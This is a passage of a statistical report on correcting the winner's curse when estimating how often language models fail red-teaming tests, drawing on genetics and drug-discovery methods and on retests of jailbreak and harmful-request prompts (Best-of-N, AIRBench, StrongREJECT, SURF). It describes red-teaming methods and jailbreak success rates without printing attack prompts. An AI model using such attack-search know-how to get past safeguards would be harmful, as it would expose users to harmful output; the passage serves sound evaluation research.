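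The example shows the winner's curse clearly, but it is a weak test of the corrections. Zhou and Wright had only the ten published results, so they filled in the other variants with artificial scores showing no effect. The selection rule is also unclear. About 480 of the 480,000 variants would have a result as strong as IL1RN's by chance, so the researchers probably didn't choose it by rank alone.

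### Six tests on UK Biobank data

Forde and colleagues had the results for every variant. They used UK Biobank, a health database with DNA from several hundred thousand volunteers, and studied body mass index (BMI), height and type 2 diabetes. For each trait, they split about 333,000 people at random into two halves and tested 7.9 million variants in each half. Each half served once as the discovery sample and once as the replication sample, which gave six tests.

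They compared conditional likelihood and empirical Bayes with two other methods. One of these, called FIQT, adjusts each p-value for the number of tests and converts it back into an effect size. The other is a new bootstrap, a method that estimates luck by simulating it:

1. Treat every measured effect as if it were the true one, and draw a simulated measurement around it with the usual error.
2. Rank the variants by their simulated measurements.
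3. At each rank, subtract the variant's original measurement from its simulated one. The difference estimates how much luck it takes to reach that rank.
4. Smooth these differences across the ranks and subtract them from the real results.

This would work badly for prompts tried only ten times, because a prompt with no failures would have none in the simulation either.

Forde and colleagues judged each correction by its mean squared error over the variants that passed the genome-wide threshold. The true effects are unknown, so they estimated this error by averaging the squared difference between the corrected effect and the replication estimate, then subtracting the replication's sampling variance. The result can be slightly negative by chance. The table shows the errors multiplied by 100,000, and smaller is better.

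| Method | BMI 1 | BMI 2 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Diabetes 1 | Diabetes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65 | 148 | 142 | 206 | 641 | 358 |
| Conditional likelihood, maximum | 167 | 162 | 457 | 408 | 811 | 217 |
| Conditional likelihood, average | 71 | 65 | 285 | 239 | 1,004 | 116 |
| Empirical Bayes, original | 36 | 58 | 109 | 146 | 2,354 | 371 |
| Empirical Bayes, constrained | 33 | 58 | 116 | 141 | 719 | 252 |
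| Bootstrap | 33 | 57 | 111 | 148 | 1,964 | −40 |
| FIQT | 39 | 56 | 115 | 149 | 2,390 | −130 |

For BMI and height, the bootstrap reduced the error by an average of 40%, the two versions of empirical Bayes in the table by 39% and 40%, and FIQT by 37%. Forde and colleagues say that no method has a clear advantage over the others.

Conditional likelihood did much worse. For height, all three of its estimates had larger errors than the uncorrected effects in both tests. It shrinks results near the threshold too much, which is also why it gave an estimate of zero for a prompt with 5 failures in 10. Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011), in *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies*, had already found that their Bayesian estimates varied less than conditional likelihood estimates and outperformed them in studies with low power.

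Empirical Bayes minimizes squared error if the population is known, but Forde and colleagues had to estimate it, and the estimate is poorest in the far tail, where the significant variants are. The constrained version in the table helps by forcing the fitted density to fall steadily toward the tail. Another version, which fixed the amount of smoothing in advance, raised the error in the first height test from 142 to 189.

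In the first diabetes test, every correction made the estimates worse, and the original empirical Bayes method nearly quadrupled the error. Only 31 variants had passed the threshold, and 29 of them had larger effects in the replication. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so their results are correlated, and after Forde and colleagues removed the near-duplicates, only two variants were left. A correction that is right on average can easily be wrong about two signals. Forde and colleagues suggest having at least 30 independent signals before relying on empirical Bayes, FIQT or their bootstrap, so 31 rewordings of one jailbreak would not be enough.

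With a looser threshold of 5×10⁻⁴, every method beat the uncorrected effects in all six tests. Empirical Bayes, the bootstrap and FIQT reduced the error by 65% to 70% on average. Luck had inflated the effects more at this threshold, so there was more to correct. Among 7.9 million variants with no effect, about 4,000 would pass by chance, and only 5,832 variants passed in the first diabetes test.

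A stricter rule increased the inflation in the 1,000-case example but reduced it for these traits. Most variants have almost no effect, while a few have effects far larger than the noise, so a strict threshold keeps mostly the large effects. Whether a stricter rule increases or reduces inflation therefore depends on how the true effects are distributed, which a red-teamer can't assume in advance.

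Forde and colleagues also ran simulations with a million variants and 30,000 or 300,000 people, varying how many variants affected the trait and how much of it they explained. The bootstrap reduced the root mean squared error among genome-wide significant variants by 15% on average. Conditional likelihood usually increased it, especially in the larger samples, where there was little inflation to correct.

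The conditions in the UK Biobank tests were about as favorable to the corrections as real data allow. Both halves came from the same database, and the researchers had removed relatives and people of non-European ancestry.

### Gene expression and shared errors

*Power, false discovery rate and Winner's Curse in eQTL studies* (Huang, Ritchie and colleagues, 2018) tested three bootstrap corrections on simulated gene expression (how active a gene is). The simulations covered 618 genes in samples of 100 to 5,000 people. For 200 of the genes, a nearby variant changed the gene's activity.

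Their method draws people from the sample at random, with repeats, until it has a group as large as the original. About 63% of the participants end up in this group, and the other 37% serve as a small replication sample. The method estimates the variant's effect in both groups and repeats the draw 200 times. The best of the three corrections was

original estimate − average of (effect in the drawn group − effect in the rest)

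This correction averages only the draws in which the drawn group again produced a significant result. At low and moderate power, all three corrections were more accurate than the raw estimates, and this one came closest to the truth overall. At high power, the raw estimates needed little correction. Huang and colleagues didn't test empirical Bayes or conditional likelihood, so their ranking covers only the bootstraps.

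A more recent comparison, *The winner's curse under dependence* (Hawinkel, Thas and Maere, 2025), covers more kinds of correction and proves that Tweedie's formula is biased when the estimates are strongly correlated. Its example uses the activity of many rapeseed genes to predict traits such as leaf width. Every gene's estimate relies on the same plants, so the errors are correlated.

Tweedie's formula can shrink results too much when their errors are correlated. Suppose the true values and the errors each have variance 1, but half of the error variance is common to all the estimates. The common part shifts every result by the same amount, so it adds no spread, and the measured results have a variance of 1.5 instead of 2. Tweedie's formula then underestimates how much the true values differ. It keeps 1 − 1/1.5, or a third, of each result's distance from the average, when it should keep half.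 Hawinkel and colleagues correct this by widening the estimated density by the average correlation, which restores the variance to 2 in this example.

In the simulations, a bootstrap and the repaired empirical Bayes methods corrected the selection bias best, but correction generally didn't improve the ranking. A red-teamer who only wants to know which prompt is worst may therefore gain little from shrinkage.

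### Predicting how many findings replicate

Palmer and Pe'er tested a correction on published studies. They started with 332 papers that examined measurable traits such as height and attempted replication. Only 100 gave enough information and followed a suitable design, and these contained 1,652 separate findings.

For each finding, they used the estimated effect to calculate the chance of a significant result in the replication sample, then added up these chances to get the expected number of replications. A variant estimated at 4 standard errors has a 98% chance of reaching p < 0.05 in a new sample of the same size if the estimate is right, but only a 52% chance if the true effect is 2 standard errors.

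The uncorrected effects predicted 1,498 replications, but there were 793. A conditional likelihood correction lowered the prediction to 888, which was still too far from the actual number to be due to chance.

Palmer and Pe'er traced the gap to two problems. Some papers had looked for replication in people of a different continental ancestry. Others gave one maximum sample size for all their variants, although many variants had missing data, so the replications looked more powerful than they were. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the corrected effects predicted 458 replications out of 707, and 457 occurred. Under a stricter standard for replication, they predicted 316, and 304 occurred.

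Those 39 papers are 12% of the original 332. Palmer and Pe'er couldn't test the correction at all in most of the others, so it didn't necessarily fail there. Still, such a good fit after filtering is suspicious. They found that random subsets with the same statistical power rarely improved the fit as much. When they put the maximum sample sizes back into the same 39 papers, the predictions no longer matched. They admit that careful reporting could be a proxy for some other difference between the papers.

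Conditional likelihood looks much better here than in the UK Biobank tests, partly because this test is easier. Palmer and Pe'er compared total counts, where an effect corrected too far can offset one not corrected enough. Forde and colleagues scored every variant separately. In the same way, a red-teamer could correctly predict how many of 22 prompts will fail again but be badly wrong about individual prompts.

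Getting the total right is already useful for planning. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a replication planned around an effect inflated by 50% will have less than half the sample it needs. *Power estimation and sample size determination for replication studies* applied empirical Bayes to findings on six diseases and found that replicating them would take much larger samples than the raw effects implied. Geneticists still use Palmer and Pe'er's correction in this way, for example in *Characterising the genetic architecture of changes in adiposity during adulthood*.

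Genetic findings can replicate despite a change of ancestry. *Ratio-Driven Lipoprotein Mapping Refines Genetic Pathways of Cardiometabolic Risk* retested links between genetic variants and blood fats in an ethnically diverse group of up to 43,214 people. Of the 163 links between variants and single measurements that had at least an 80% chance of replicating, 140 did. However, earlier studies had linked all these regions of the genome to blood fats, so these links were more likely to replicate than new findings.

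### A marker in place of the cause

Ancestry matters partly because a reported variant often isn't the one that affects the trait. Most studies read only selected variants, known as markers, and a marker can be linked to a disease merely because people tend to inherit it with the causal variant. In the simulations by Zhou and Wright, a marker's effect, measured in standard errors, is r times that of the causal variant, where r is the correlation between the two variants.

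Suppose the causal variant has a true effect of 4 standard errors and r is 0.5, so the marker's true effect is 2. If the study reports only results above 3, the marker will pass 16% of the time, and its estimated effect in those cases will average 3.5. That is inflated by three quarters, but it is still below the causal variant's true effect. Correcting for selection would bring the estimate back to 2, which is right for the marker but only half the causal variant's effect.

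Faye and Bull (2011), in *Two-stage study designs combining genome-wide association studies*, show that measuring the causal variant itself doesn't avoid the winner's curse if the measurement uses the same people. In the example, the errors at the two variants also have a correlation of 0.5, so half of the marker's 1.5 standard errors of luck carries over. The causal variant would measure about 4.8 instead of 4.

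Faye and Bull used 200 simulated data sets based on real DNA. In one gene, selection inflated the effects of two markers by similar amounts, 157% and 152%. One marker had a correlation of 0.48 with a combined score for the gene's other rare variants, and the other had a correlation of 0.78. Selection inflated the score's effect by 47% when it was based on the less correlated marker and by 113% when it was based on the more correlated one.

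A genetic marker tends to understate the effect of the causal variant for which it is a proxy. A prompt found by red-teaming is similarly a proxy for a failure mode, but when it is chosen as the worst of its kind, it tends to overstate how often that failure mode occurs.

Testing a group of variants together doesn't remove the inflation or the mismatch. Soave, Hayalioglu and Sun (2025), in *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis*, simulated a gene with 11 rare variants, four of which affected a trait. The weighted average effect was 0.74 for those four and 0.30 for all 11. In the 26% of simulations with a significant result, the estimated group average was 0.67. A bootstrap correction lowered it to 0.40 and conditional likelihood to 0.36. Both are close to the group's true average of 0.30, but only about half the average effect of the four variants that affected the trait. Similarly, a failure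 mode's average rate can hide a few very effective prompts.

Conditional likelihood did well in this test because the simulation suited it. Soave and colleagues simulated 2,000 measurements of one fixed effect and kept the significant ones, whereas each UK Biobank test covered thousands of variants with different effects.

Selection on the group average also distorted the individual estimates in opposite directions. When Soave and colleagues reversed the effect of one causal variant, the significant results came mostly from samples in which that variant happened to look weak. Its estimated effect averaged −0.51, although the true value was −0.93, while the other three variants looked stronger than they were.

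### Why genetics suits these corrections

Shrinkage succeeds in genetics largely because the records are complete. Forde and colleagues could estimate the population because they had results for all 7.9 million variants, including those with no detectable effect. Palmer and Pe'er had only the findings each paper reported, sometimes just one, so they had to use a correction that treats every variant separately.

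The errors in the genetic estimates are also close to normal, which Tweedie's formula and the usual genetic corrections rely on. In the UK Biobank tests, even the rarest variants appeared about 3,300 times in each half of the data, compared with the 10 tries a prompt might get.

Most effects are also tiny, so zero is a sensible value to shrink toward. *Genome-wide association study and polygenic risk prediction of hypothyroidism* retested 176 newly found variants in about 35,000 patients and 492,000 other people, and 110 of the variants reached p < 0.05. Even with so many people, the replication had limited power to detect an odds ratio of 1.03, which was typical for these variants.

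Finally, geneticists decide which variants to test, sometimes millions of them, before they see any results, whereas automated red-teaming often generates new prompts that resemble the ones that have just succeeded.

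## Which population should an estimate be pulled toward?

Anyone who uses shrinkage has to decide which cases belong together, and this is the first point on which supporters and critics disagree. Supporters treat it as a modelling problem that good records can solve. Critics reply that a red-teamer's population is whatever the search happened to produce, so the estimate for one prompt depends on choices that have nothing to do with that prompt. The objection has some merit, because reasonable-looking choices of population can move the 30% estimate from the 1,000-case example down to 20% or up to 42%.

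### The same average with a different shape

Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 cases fail 2% of the time and the other 200 fail 42% of the time. The average failure rate is still 10%, as it was under Beta(1,9), but the estimate for a case that fails 5 times in 10 changes. The chance of that result is less than one in a million for a case with a true rate of 2%, and 22% for a case with a true rate of 42%. Almost every case with 5 failures therefore comes from the 42% group, so the right estimate is 42%.

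The rule "at least 5 failures in 10" would select about 84 cases here. Their measured rates average 57%, but their true rates are all 42%, so the inflation is 15 points. A red-teamer who shrank the measured rates with Beta(1,9), perhaps because that prior had fitted an earlier campaign well, would report an average of 33.5%, which is a correction of 23.5 points instead of the 15 needed.

Fitting a new Beta distribution to the data helps less than one might hope. The last column below uses the Beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the two groups combined, roughly Beta(0.25, 2.26).

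| Failures in 10 | Correct estimate for the two groups | Beta(1,9) | Beta with matching mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 15% | 18% |
| 3 | 41% | 20% | 26% |
| 5 | 42% | 30% | 42% |
| 7 | 42% | 40% | 58% |

The refitted version happens to be right at 5 failures, but it is far too low at 3 and far too high at 7, because no Beta distribution can have peaks at both 2% and 42%.

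A plot of the counts would show the problem. The two groups would produce about 655 cases with no failures, 140 with one and 33 with two, but then the counts would rise to 40 with three and 50 with four. Under Beta(1,9), the counts keep falling as the number of failures increases.

Failure rates on real prompts can cluster at the extremes. Murray and colleagues list 60 wordings of the 2+5=7 question. Claude Haiku 4.5 never answered "no" to 16 of them, always answered "no" to 33, and gave mixed answers to the other 11.

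### Families of prompts

Prompts also come in families, such as rewordings of one jailbreak, and members of a family tend to succeed or fail together. Senn analyzes the same situation with drugs, where chemists who find a promising structure usually test a whole class of similar compounds. If every compound's effect were an independent draw from one known population, it wouldn't matter that a compound was noticed because it scored highest. But when compounds belong to classes, the simple formula gives the wrong answer because it leaves out the other members of the class.

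Let the true effects have mean 0 and variance 1 across all classes. Of that variance, γ² lies between compounds of the same class and the remaining 1 − γ² lies between classes. Each measurement has error variance σ². In a large class, the other members' results reveal the class average c almost exactly, and the estimate for a compound that measured x is close to

c + γ²/(γ² + σ²) × (x − c)

The simple formula gives x/(1 + σ²), whatever the rest of the class did.

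In Senn's numerical example, σ² is 0.5, the best compound measures 3 and the others average 1. The simple estimate is 2. For a class of 100 compounds, Senn's exact formula gives these estimates:

| Variance within the class, γ² | Estimate for the best compound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.19 |

Using the class raises the target from 0 to about 1, which pushes the estimate up. It also puts less weight on the compound's own measurement, which pushes the estimate down. With these numbers, the two effects cancel at γ² = 0.5. The simple estimate is too high on one side of that value and too low on the other.

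Suppose the true failure rates in one family of red-teaming prompts follow Beta(1,19), with a mean of 5%, and those in another follow Beta(6,14), with a mean of 30%. A prompt with 5 failures in 10 gets an estimate of 6/30, or 20%, in the first family and 11/30, or 37%, in the second. Shrinking both estimates toward the general Beta(1,9) population would give 30% for each.

Once the calculation includes the siblings' results, knowing that a prompt was the best of its family adds no information. But a report may give only the winner's result. Lu and Deng calculated the estimate a reader should use in that case, for the best of ten compounds with γ² = 0.5 and an error variance of 4. A typical winner measures 3.25, which the simple formula reduces to 0.65. The exact estimate, which accounts for the unseen siblings, is 0.40.

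Lu and Deng also found that the simple formula can err in the opposite direction, giving too low a result when the siblings share more of their measurement error than of their true effects. A judge that was unusually harsh on a whole batch of prompts would have this effect. The harshness would raise every score in the batch, so it couldn't explain why one prompt scored higher than the others.

A red-teamer with many families can estimate γ² from the data, but one with a single family can't, because there is nothing to compare the family with. Senn points out that γ² then has to come entirely from the prior. It is also unclear where to stop grouping, since one class of compounds may resemble several others.

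*Simultaneous inference* (Efron, 2008) shows that pooling unlike groups can hide differences in one group and produce doubtful ones in another. Efron used brain scans comparing six dyslexic children with six others at 15,443 locations, and a standard procedure set to keep false discoveries to about 10% of the locations it flags. When he ran the procedure on the whole brain, it flagged 198 locations, nine of them in the back half. When he analysed the halves separately, it flagged 281 in the front and none in the back.

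Many of the flagged locations lay in one band toward the front, where even the low scores were higher than elsewhere. Efron analysed that band by itself, and none of its locations stood out from their neighbours. Similarly, a prompt with a 50% failure rate stands out in a family that averages 5% but not in one that averages 45%. In the second case, the developer should investigate the family.

Splitting can leave groups too small for a fully separate analysis, which Efron thinks needs at least a few hundred cases. In *Rejoinder* (2008), he remarks that the problems to analyse together are not always "All the ones the investigator put on my desk", and admits that he has worked on the question of which ones to include without solving it.

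### When each batch grows out of the last

Automated red-teaming creates a further difficulty. SURF, the search tool that Murray and colleagues built, shows how. It works with attributes, which are short descriptions of a prompt such as "The query is in Russian". One round goes like this:

1. For each of about 360 new prompts, the tool draws up to five attributes, and a language model writes a prompt that fits them all.
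2. The target model answers each prompt, and a judge scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates a rubric.
3. The tool merges the new prompts with the best ones from earlier rounds, keeps a fixed number of top scorers in a buffer and drops the rest.
4. It gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the buffer's prompts that have that attribute, and draws the next round's attributes in proportion to these weights.

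In the first round the buffer is empty, so every attribute is equally likely. Suppose the buffer later holds three prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70. If the first two ask for a yes-or-no answer and only the third mentions a law, the weights are 170 and 70, and the next round will draw the yes-or-no attribute about 2.4 times as often as the legal one.

Empirical Bayes assumes that cases are exchangeable, meaning that only their results distinguish them. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) notes that this assumption often fails even across a company's online experiments, which are not derived from one another. A search like SURF violates the assumption by design. A prompt from round ten exists because earlier prompts with similar attributes scored well, so its round number is evidence about its failure rate before anyone runs it.

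Suppose the true failure rates follow Beta(1,9) in an early round, with a mean of 10%, and Beta(4,6) in a late round, with a mean of 40%. A red-teamer who pools equal numbers of rates from both rounds and fits a beta distribution by matching the mean and variance gets Beta(1,3).

| Failures in 10 | Early round | Late round | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 30% | 21% |
| 5 | 30% | 45% | 43% |
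| 8 | 45% | 60% | 64% |

The pooled estimate is much too high for early prompts. It is also too high for late prompts at 8 failures. The gap between rounds makes prompts look more varied than they are within either round, so the pooled formula gives each measurement too much weight.

The search also determines the average that the estimates shrink toward. In *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), which looks for false or unsupported answers from meeting assistants, a search that learned from its results found 2.5 times as many failures per attempt as random probing. *CART* (2026), another adaptive red-teaming system, gave fewer tests to prompts about the model's identity than to other categories, although the identity prompts had the highest failure rate. The *CART* paper warns that a category's share of tests does not estimate how common the problem is in the real world. The overall failure rate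 of such a run depends on those shares, and a longer or greedier search would produce a different rate.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* measured how fast a population can change. When the model started from a one-sentence instruction, 75% to 100% of its first rewrites improved its accuracy at classifying questions. In later rounds, across all settings, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they started from. The study therefore fitted one population to the first round and another to the rest.

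Shrinking within a round worked well on average. With 16 test questions, the winners' measured advantage over the other candidates in their round was 5.0 points too high, and shrinkage brought it to within 0.6 points of the true value. The loop's own logs were enough to estimate how far to shrink, though the estimate from any single run was imprecise. This supports using shrinkage in adaptive searches if the red-teamer shrinks each round separately.

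### Tests that nobody recorded

SURF's buffer holds only the top-scoring cases, so a red-teamer who saves only the buffer loses the rest of the tested population. The same thing happens when someone tries prompts in a chat window and writes down only the ones that worked.

Lost tests make the estimated population look worse than the real one, and the correction can end up either too strong or too weak. In the 1,000-case example, the 22 reported cases have a true average of 32.5%. This is what a standard beta-binomial fit would give for them, depending on what the red-teamer saved:

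| Cases saved | Average estimate for the 22 reported cases |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 32.5% |
| At least 1 failure | 19% |
| At least 3 failures | 37% |
| At least 5 failures | 55% |

In the last three rows, the estimated variation between cases is zero, so every case's estimate is the average of the log. When only the cases with no failures are missing, that average is too low for the reported cases, so the correction is too strong. As more cases go missing, the average rises and the correction weakens. When the log contains only the reported cases, their average stays at 55%, and shrinkage corrects none of the inflation.

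Shrinkage can still work when some tests are missing. Suppose the red-teamer tries every prompt once, discards those that didn't fail, and then tries each remaining prompt 10 more times, counting only the new tries. The remaining prompts' true failure rates follow Beta(2,9), and fitting a distribution to the new counts alone would recover this. A prompt with 5 new failures gets an estimate of 7/21, or 33%, which is correct. Shrinkage goes wrong when it is applied to the same results that were used to choose what to save.

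If the red-teamer knows the rule for saving cases, a better fit is possible. When the log holds only cases with at least c failures, the probability of each count becomes

P(k) / P(c or more failures)

with a and b still to be estimated. This infers the missing part of the population from the shape of the rest, so it depends heavily on the Beta distribution being right. Saving one extra number is safer. A note that 474 further prompts had no failures in 10 tries restores everything the ordinary fit needs, even if nobody kept the prompts.

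### How many different prompts were there?

Near-copies create another problem, because a thousand prompts that include many of them may carry far less information about the population than a thousand independent prompts. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, tested a correction for this on four sets of attacks from Garak, with 36 to 64 prompts in each. They ran every prompt 25 times on two small open models.

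Their method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups prompts whose numbers are similar. It treats the number of groups as unknown and averages over the plausible values. It gives all prompts in a group the same success rate and averages over groups to get the overall rate, so forty versions of one attack don't count forty times.

Accounting for the groups reduced the average error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%, compared with models that ignored them. Ordinary methods had overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. One set of attacks tried to make the two models output raw terminal control codes. The plain success rates were 31% and 21%, but the grouped estimates were 26% and 24%, so most of the apparent difference between the models disappeared.

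The study is good evidence that families matter in attack data, but it didn't select the worst prompts and retest them. Its assumption that similar prompts share one failure rate is also risky. For example, the wordings of the 2+5=7 question mean nearly the same thing, yet their failure rates range from 0% to 100%. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest letting rates vary within a group as a possible extension.

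*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) reports a more extreme figure for people who try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best score. Pools of 105 to 111 candidate prompts behaved like roughly 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts written by a language model were the least varied, with 100 of them equivalent to about 2 to 4 independent prompts, compared with 14 to 24 for handwritten prompts or paraphrases. A correction that treated all the candidates as independent overshot so much that it was worse than no correction.

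Red-teamers shouldn't apply that figure directly to their own results. On a benchmark, all the candidates answer the same questions, so much of the chance error in their scores is shared. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured how much this matters in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* by choosing among eight configurations of one model with a budget of 64 questions. The winner's score was 3.1 points too high when every configuration answered the same 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, and 18.9 points too high when each answered 8 questions of its own. Part of the difference arises because sharing lets each configuration answer more questions.

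In red-teaming, each prompt gets its own responses, so even identical prompts can have different measured failure rates by chance. If a red-teamer runs 100 copies of a prompt ten times each, and its true failure rate is 10%, the highest measured rate will be about 39% on average. The copies count as only one prompt when estimating how failure rates vary between prompts, even though they give 100 chances to measure a high rate by luck.

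Viakhirev and colleagues also prove a limit on that luck which requires no population at all. When M measurements have independent errors whose variances add up to V, the highest measurement exceeds the highest true value on average by no more than

√((M − 1)/(2M)) × √V

For ten copies of the 10% prompt, run ten times each, V is 0.09 and the limit is 20 percentage points. The actual excess is about 16 points. Someone who distrusts every choice of population could still use this limit to judge whether luck could explain a high score.

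### Better populations, and the records they need

Supporters of shrinkage have a remedy for each of these problems, but most of the remedies need information that the red-teamer has to save during the search.

| Population | What the red-teamer has to record |
|---|---|
| Separate for each family or round | Each prompt's parent, family and round, including prompts that never failed |
| Predicted from the prompt's features | The features of every tested prompt, chosen without looking at its result |
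| Some cases that never fail | The number of tries and failures for every case, with enough tries to detect rare failures |
| More room for extreme cases | All results, not only the extreme ones, and how the red-teamer produced each case |

Small families have too little data to serve as their own populations, so the usual compromise is a hierarchical model. It shrinks each prompt's estimate toward its family's average and each family's average toward that of the whole collection, with more shrinkage where there is less data. A new family with three prompts stays close to the overall average, while one with 300 is estimated mostly from its own results.

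**Features.** A red-teamer can predict each prompt's failure rate from its language, topic or other attributes and shrink toward the prediction, much as Fogliato and colleagues did with benchmark topics. SURF already stores the attributes of the prompts in its buffer, and would only have to keep them for the rest. *ProEval* (2026) models the space of possible prompts, so that results from a few prompts can guide the search for failures and estimate the language model's average performance. Its starting assumptions matter, because generic ones fit the complicated pattern of language-model failures poorly. Predictions from features also miss differences that the features don't capture, such as the one between "true" and "correct" in the arithmetic question.

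**Prompts that never fail.** Suppose half of all prompts never fail and the true failure rates of the other half follow Beta(2,8). The average is still 10%. A prompt with 5 failures in 10 tries must belong to the second half, so its estimate is 7/20, or 35%, instead of 30%. A prompt with no failures in 10 tries gets 1.7% instead of 5%. Ten tries are too few to identify the prompts that never fail, since a prompt that fails 1% of the time also shows no failures in about 90% of such tests. If the judge wrongly flags some harmless answers, prompts that never fail will have a measured failure rate equal to the judge's false-positive rate, so the model should place them at that rate instead of zero.

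Very large values are so rare in a normal population that shrinkage treats them mostly as luck. In the self-improvement study, the normal model predicted the fraction of a winner's advantage that was real with an average error of 0.064. Using the actual distribution of effects reduced the error to 0.034. The normal model tended to shrink too little because a few disastrous rewrites made the candidates look more varied than most of them were.

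*Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) reports that simple shrinkage performs poorly when most effects are near zero and a few are truly large. A "limited translation" version reduces or removes the correction for outliers, which protects real ones but also leaves a very lucky result almost uncorrected.

The paper uses ordinary shrinkage for its own data, from seventeen Facebook experiments on the wording, images and buttons of messages. Each version combined the same few elements, so none was likely to be vastly better than the rest. A red-teamer could make the same argument for a set of light rewordings if earlier tests had shown that such changes matter little, but not for the arithmetic wordings.

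Using a borrowed population can give worse results than using none. The self-improvement study used a rule based on populations from pilot runs to choose which rewrites to accept. On mathematics problems, where the pilot was a single run, loops that used the rule ended 5.7 points below loops that accepted every apparent improvement.

A red-teamer who tries several populations after seeing the results can choose the one that gives the most alarming or most reassuring estimate, which makes the correction itself a source of selection bias. Fixing the families and the form of the population before the discovery round prevents this. If the counts then show that the chosen form is wrong, the red-teamer can report the estimate under both the original and the revised population, so that readers can see how much the choice changes it.

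## What happened when discovered failures were tested again

Several research groups have retested known model failures, and the failure rates usually fell. Some groups ran the original prompt again, some reworded it, and some wrote new prompts for the same failure mode. Only rerunning the original prompt under the same conditions isolates the effect of luck.

### Prompts that had failed once

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that text, image and audio prompts that had already drawn a harmful answer did so again in 30%, 25% and 15% of new samples, respectively (the paper's introduction gives a figure of about 20%). If a prompt's measured rate is based only on that first harmful answer, it is 100%, so the rates on retesting are 70 to 85 percentage points lower. Luck alone can produce falls of that size. In the Beta(1,9) population of the 1,000-case example,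 a prompt that fails on its only try has an expected true rate of 2/11, or 18%.

Averages like these can hide large differences between prompts. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues odd behaviour by open models. The researchers started from transcripts in which a model had already shown the behaviour, grouped similar prompts into patterns, and sampled many new responses to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses, while others appeared consistently.

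Shrinkage could not have told such prompts apart from one response each, because every prompt that failed has the same record and so gets the same estimate, (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). The red-teamer couldn't have fitted a and b either, because single responses are enough to estimate the average failure rate but not how much that rate varies between prompts.

Suppose the average is 10%. These three populations would produce the same discovery log, but they call for very different corrections:

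| Population | Right estimate after 1 failure in 1 try | Share of prompts that would fail twice in 2 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 10% of the time | 10% | 1% |
| Beta(1,9) | 18% | 1.8% |
| One prompt in ten always fails, the rest never do | 100% | 10% |

A second response to each prompt would start to distinguish them, as the last column shows. A red-teamer who plans to use shrinkage therefore needs at least two responses per prompt in the discovery round, even if that means trying fewer prompts.

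### Five responses, then 150

A more informative retest used several responses to every prompt in both rounds. Keita Broadwater and Akin Broadwater ran it for *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, using all 5,694 prompts in AIRBench, a benchmark of requests sorted by type of risk. They sampled five responses to each prompt from two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and then 150 more in a separate run. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted a response as a failure if it gave harmful content or didn't properly refuse a harmful task.

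| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate, 5 responses per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Overall failure rate, 150 responses per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 | 1,554 | 290 |
| Failed in both runs | 764 | 76 |
| Failed only in the 5-response run | 7 | 8 |
| Failed only in the 150-response run | 790 | 214 |

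The overall rates barely moved because both runs covered every prompt, with no selection. Five responses per prompt were enough to measure how often Qwen fails across the benchmark, but they missed half of the prompts that failed at least once in 150 tries.

The winner's curse shows up when we look only at the prompts that failed in the first run. For Qwen, 771 prompts produced all of that run's failures, about 2,135, for an average failure rate of 55%. In the second run, 790 other prompts also produced failures, yet the overall rate hardly changed, so the original 771 must have failed less often than before.

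For Gemma, the 84 prompts had an average failure rate of 43% in the first run and can't have averaged more than about 41% in the second. The actual drop could be much larger, because the study reports whether each group of prompts failed again but not how often.

The researchers used a low temperature, 0.2, and the same judge throughout, which made repeat results more likely to agree. Any consistent errors by the judge would recur. The judge's verdicts matched one author's on 80% of 200 responses.

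### Predicting the second run from the first

The published totals are enough to try the beta-binomial model on these prompts. The calculation below is this report's, not the study's, and uses only the five-response totals to predict how many prompts would fail at least once in 150 responses.

Under a Beta(a,b) population, the chance that a prompt has no failures in n tries is

[b × (b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)] / [(a + b) × (a + b + 1) × … × (a + b + n − 1)]

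Qwen's overall failure rate was 7.5%, so a/(a + b) is 0.075. Of the 5,694 prompts, 4,923 (86.5%) had no failures in five tries. The formula gives that share when a + b is about 0.59, so a is about 0.044 and b is about 0.55.

With n = 150 and the same a and b, the formula gives 74.4%, so about 1,456 prompts would be expected to fail at least once. In fact, 1,554 did. For Gemma, a + b is about 1.09, and the expected number is 210 prompts, while 290 actually failed at least once.

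The same study also tested 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, on Qwen. It did so with and without a system message about safety, and scored the responses by two different rules. Here the second stage added 20 responses to the first five, for a total of 25. Repeating the calculation for all six sets of counts gives this:

| Prompts and scoring rule | Failed in first 5 | Predicted to fail by the end | Did fail |
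|---|---|---|---|
| AIRBench, Qwen, 150 responses | 771 | 1,456 | 1,554 |
| AIRBench, Gemma, 150 responses | 84 | 210 | 290 |
| StrongREJECT, no safety message, AIRBench rule | 36 | 54 | 57 |
| StrongREJECT, no safety message, its own rule | 34 | 49 | 50 |
| StrongREJECT, safety message, AIRBench rule | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| StrongREJECT, safety message, its own rule | 8 | 14 | 16 |

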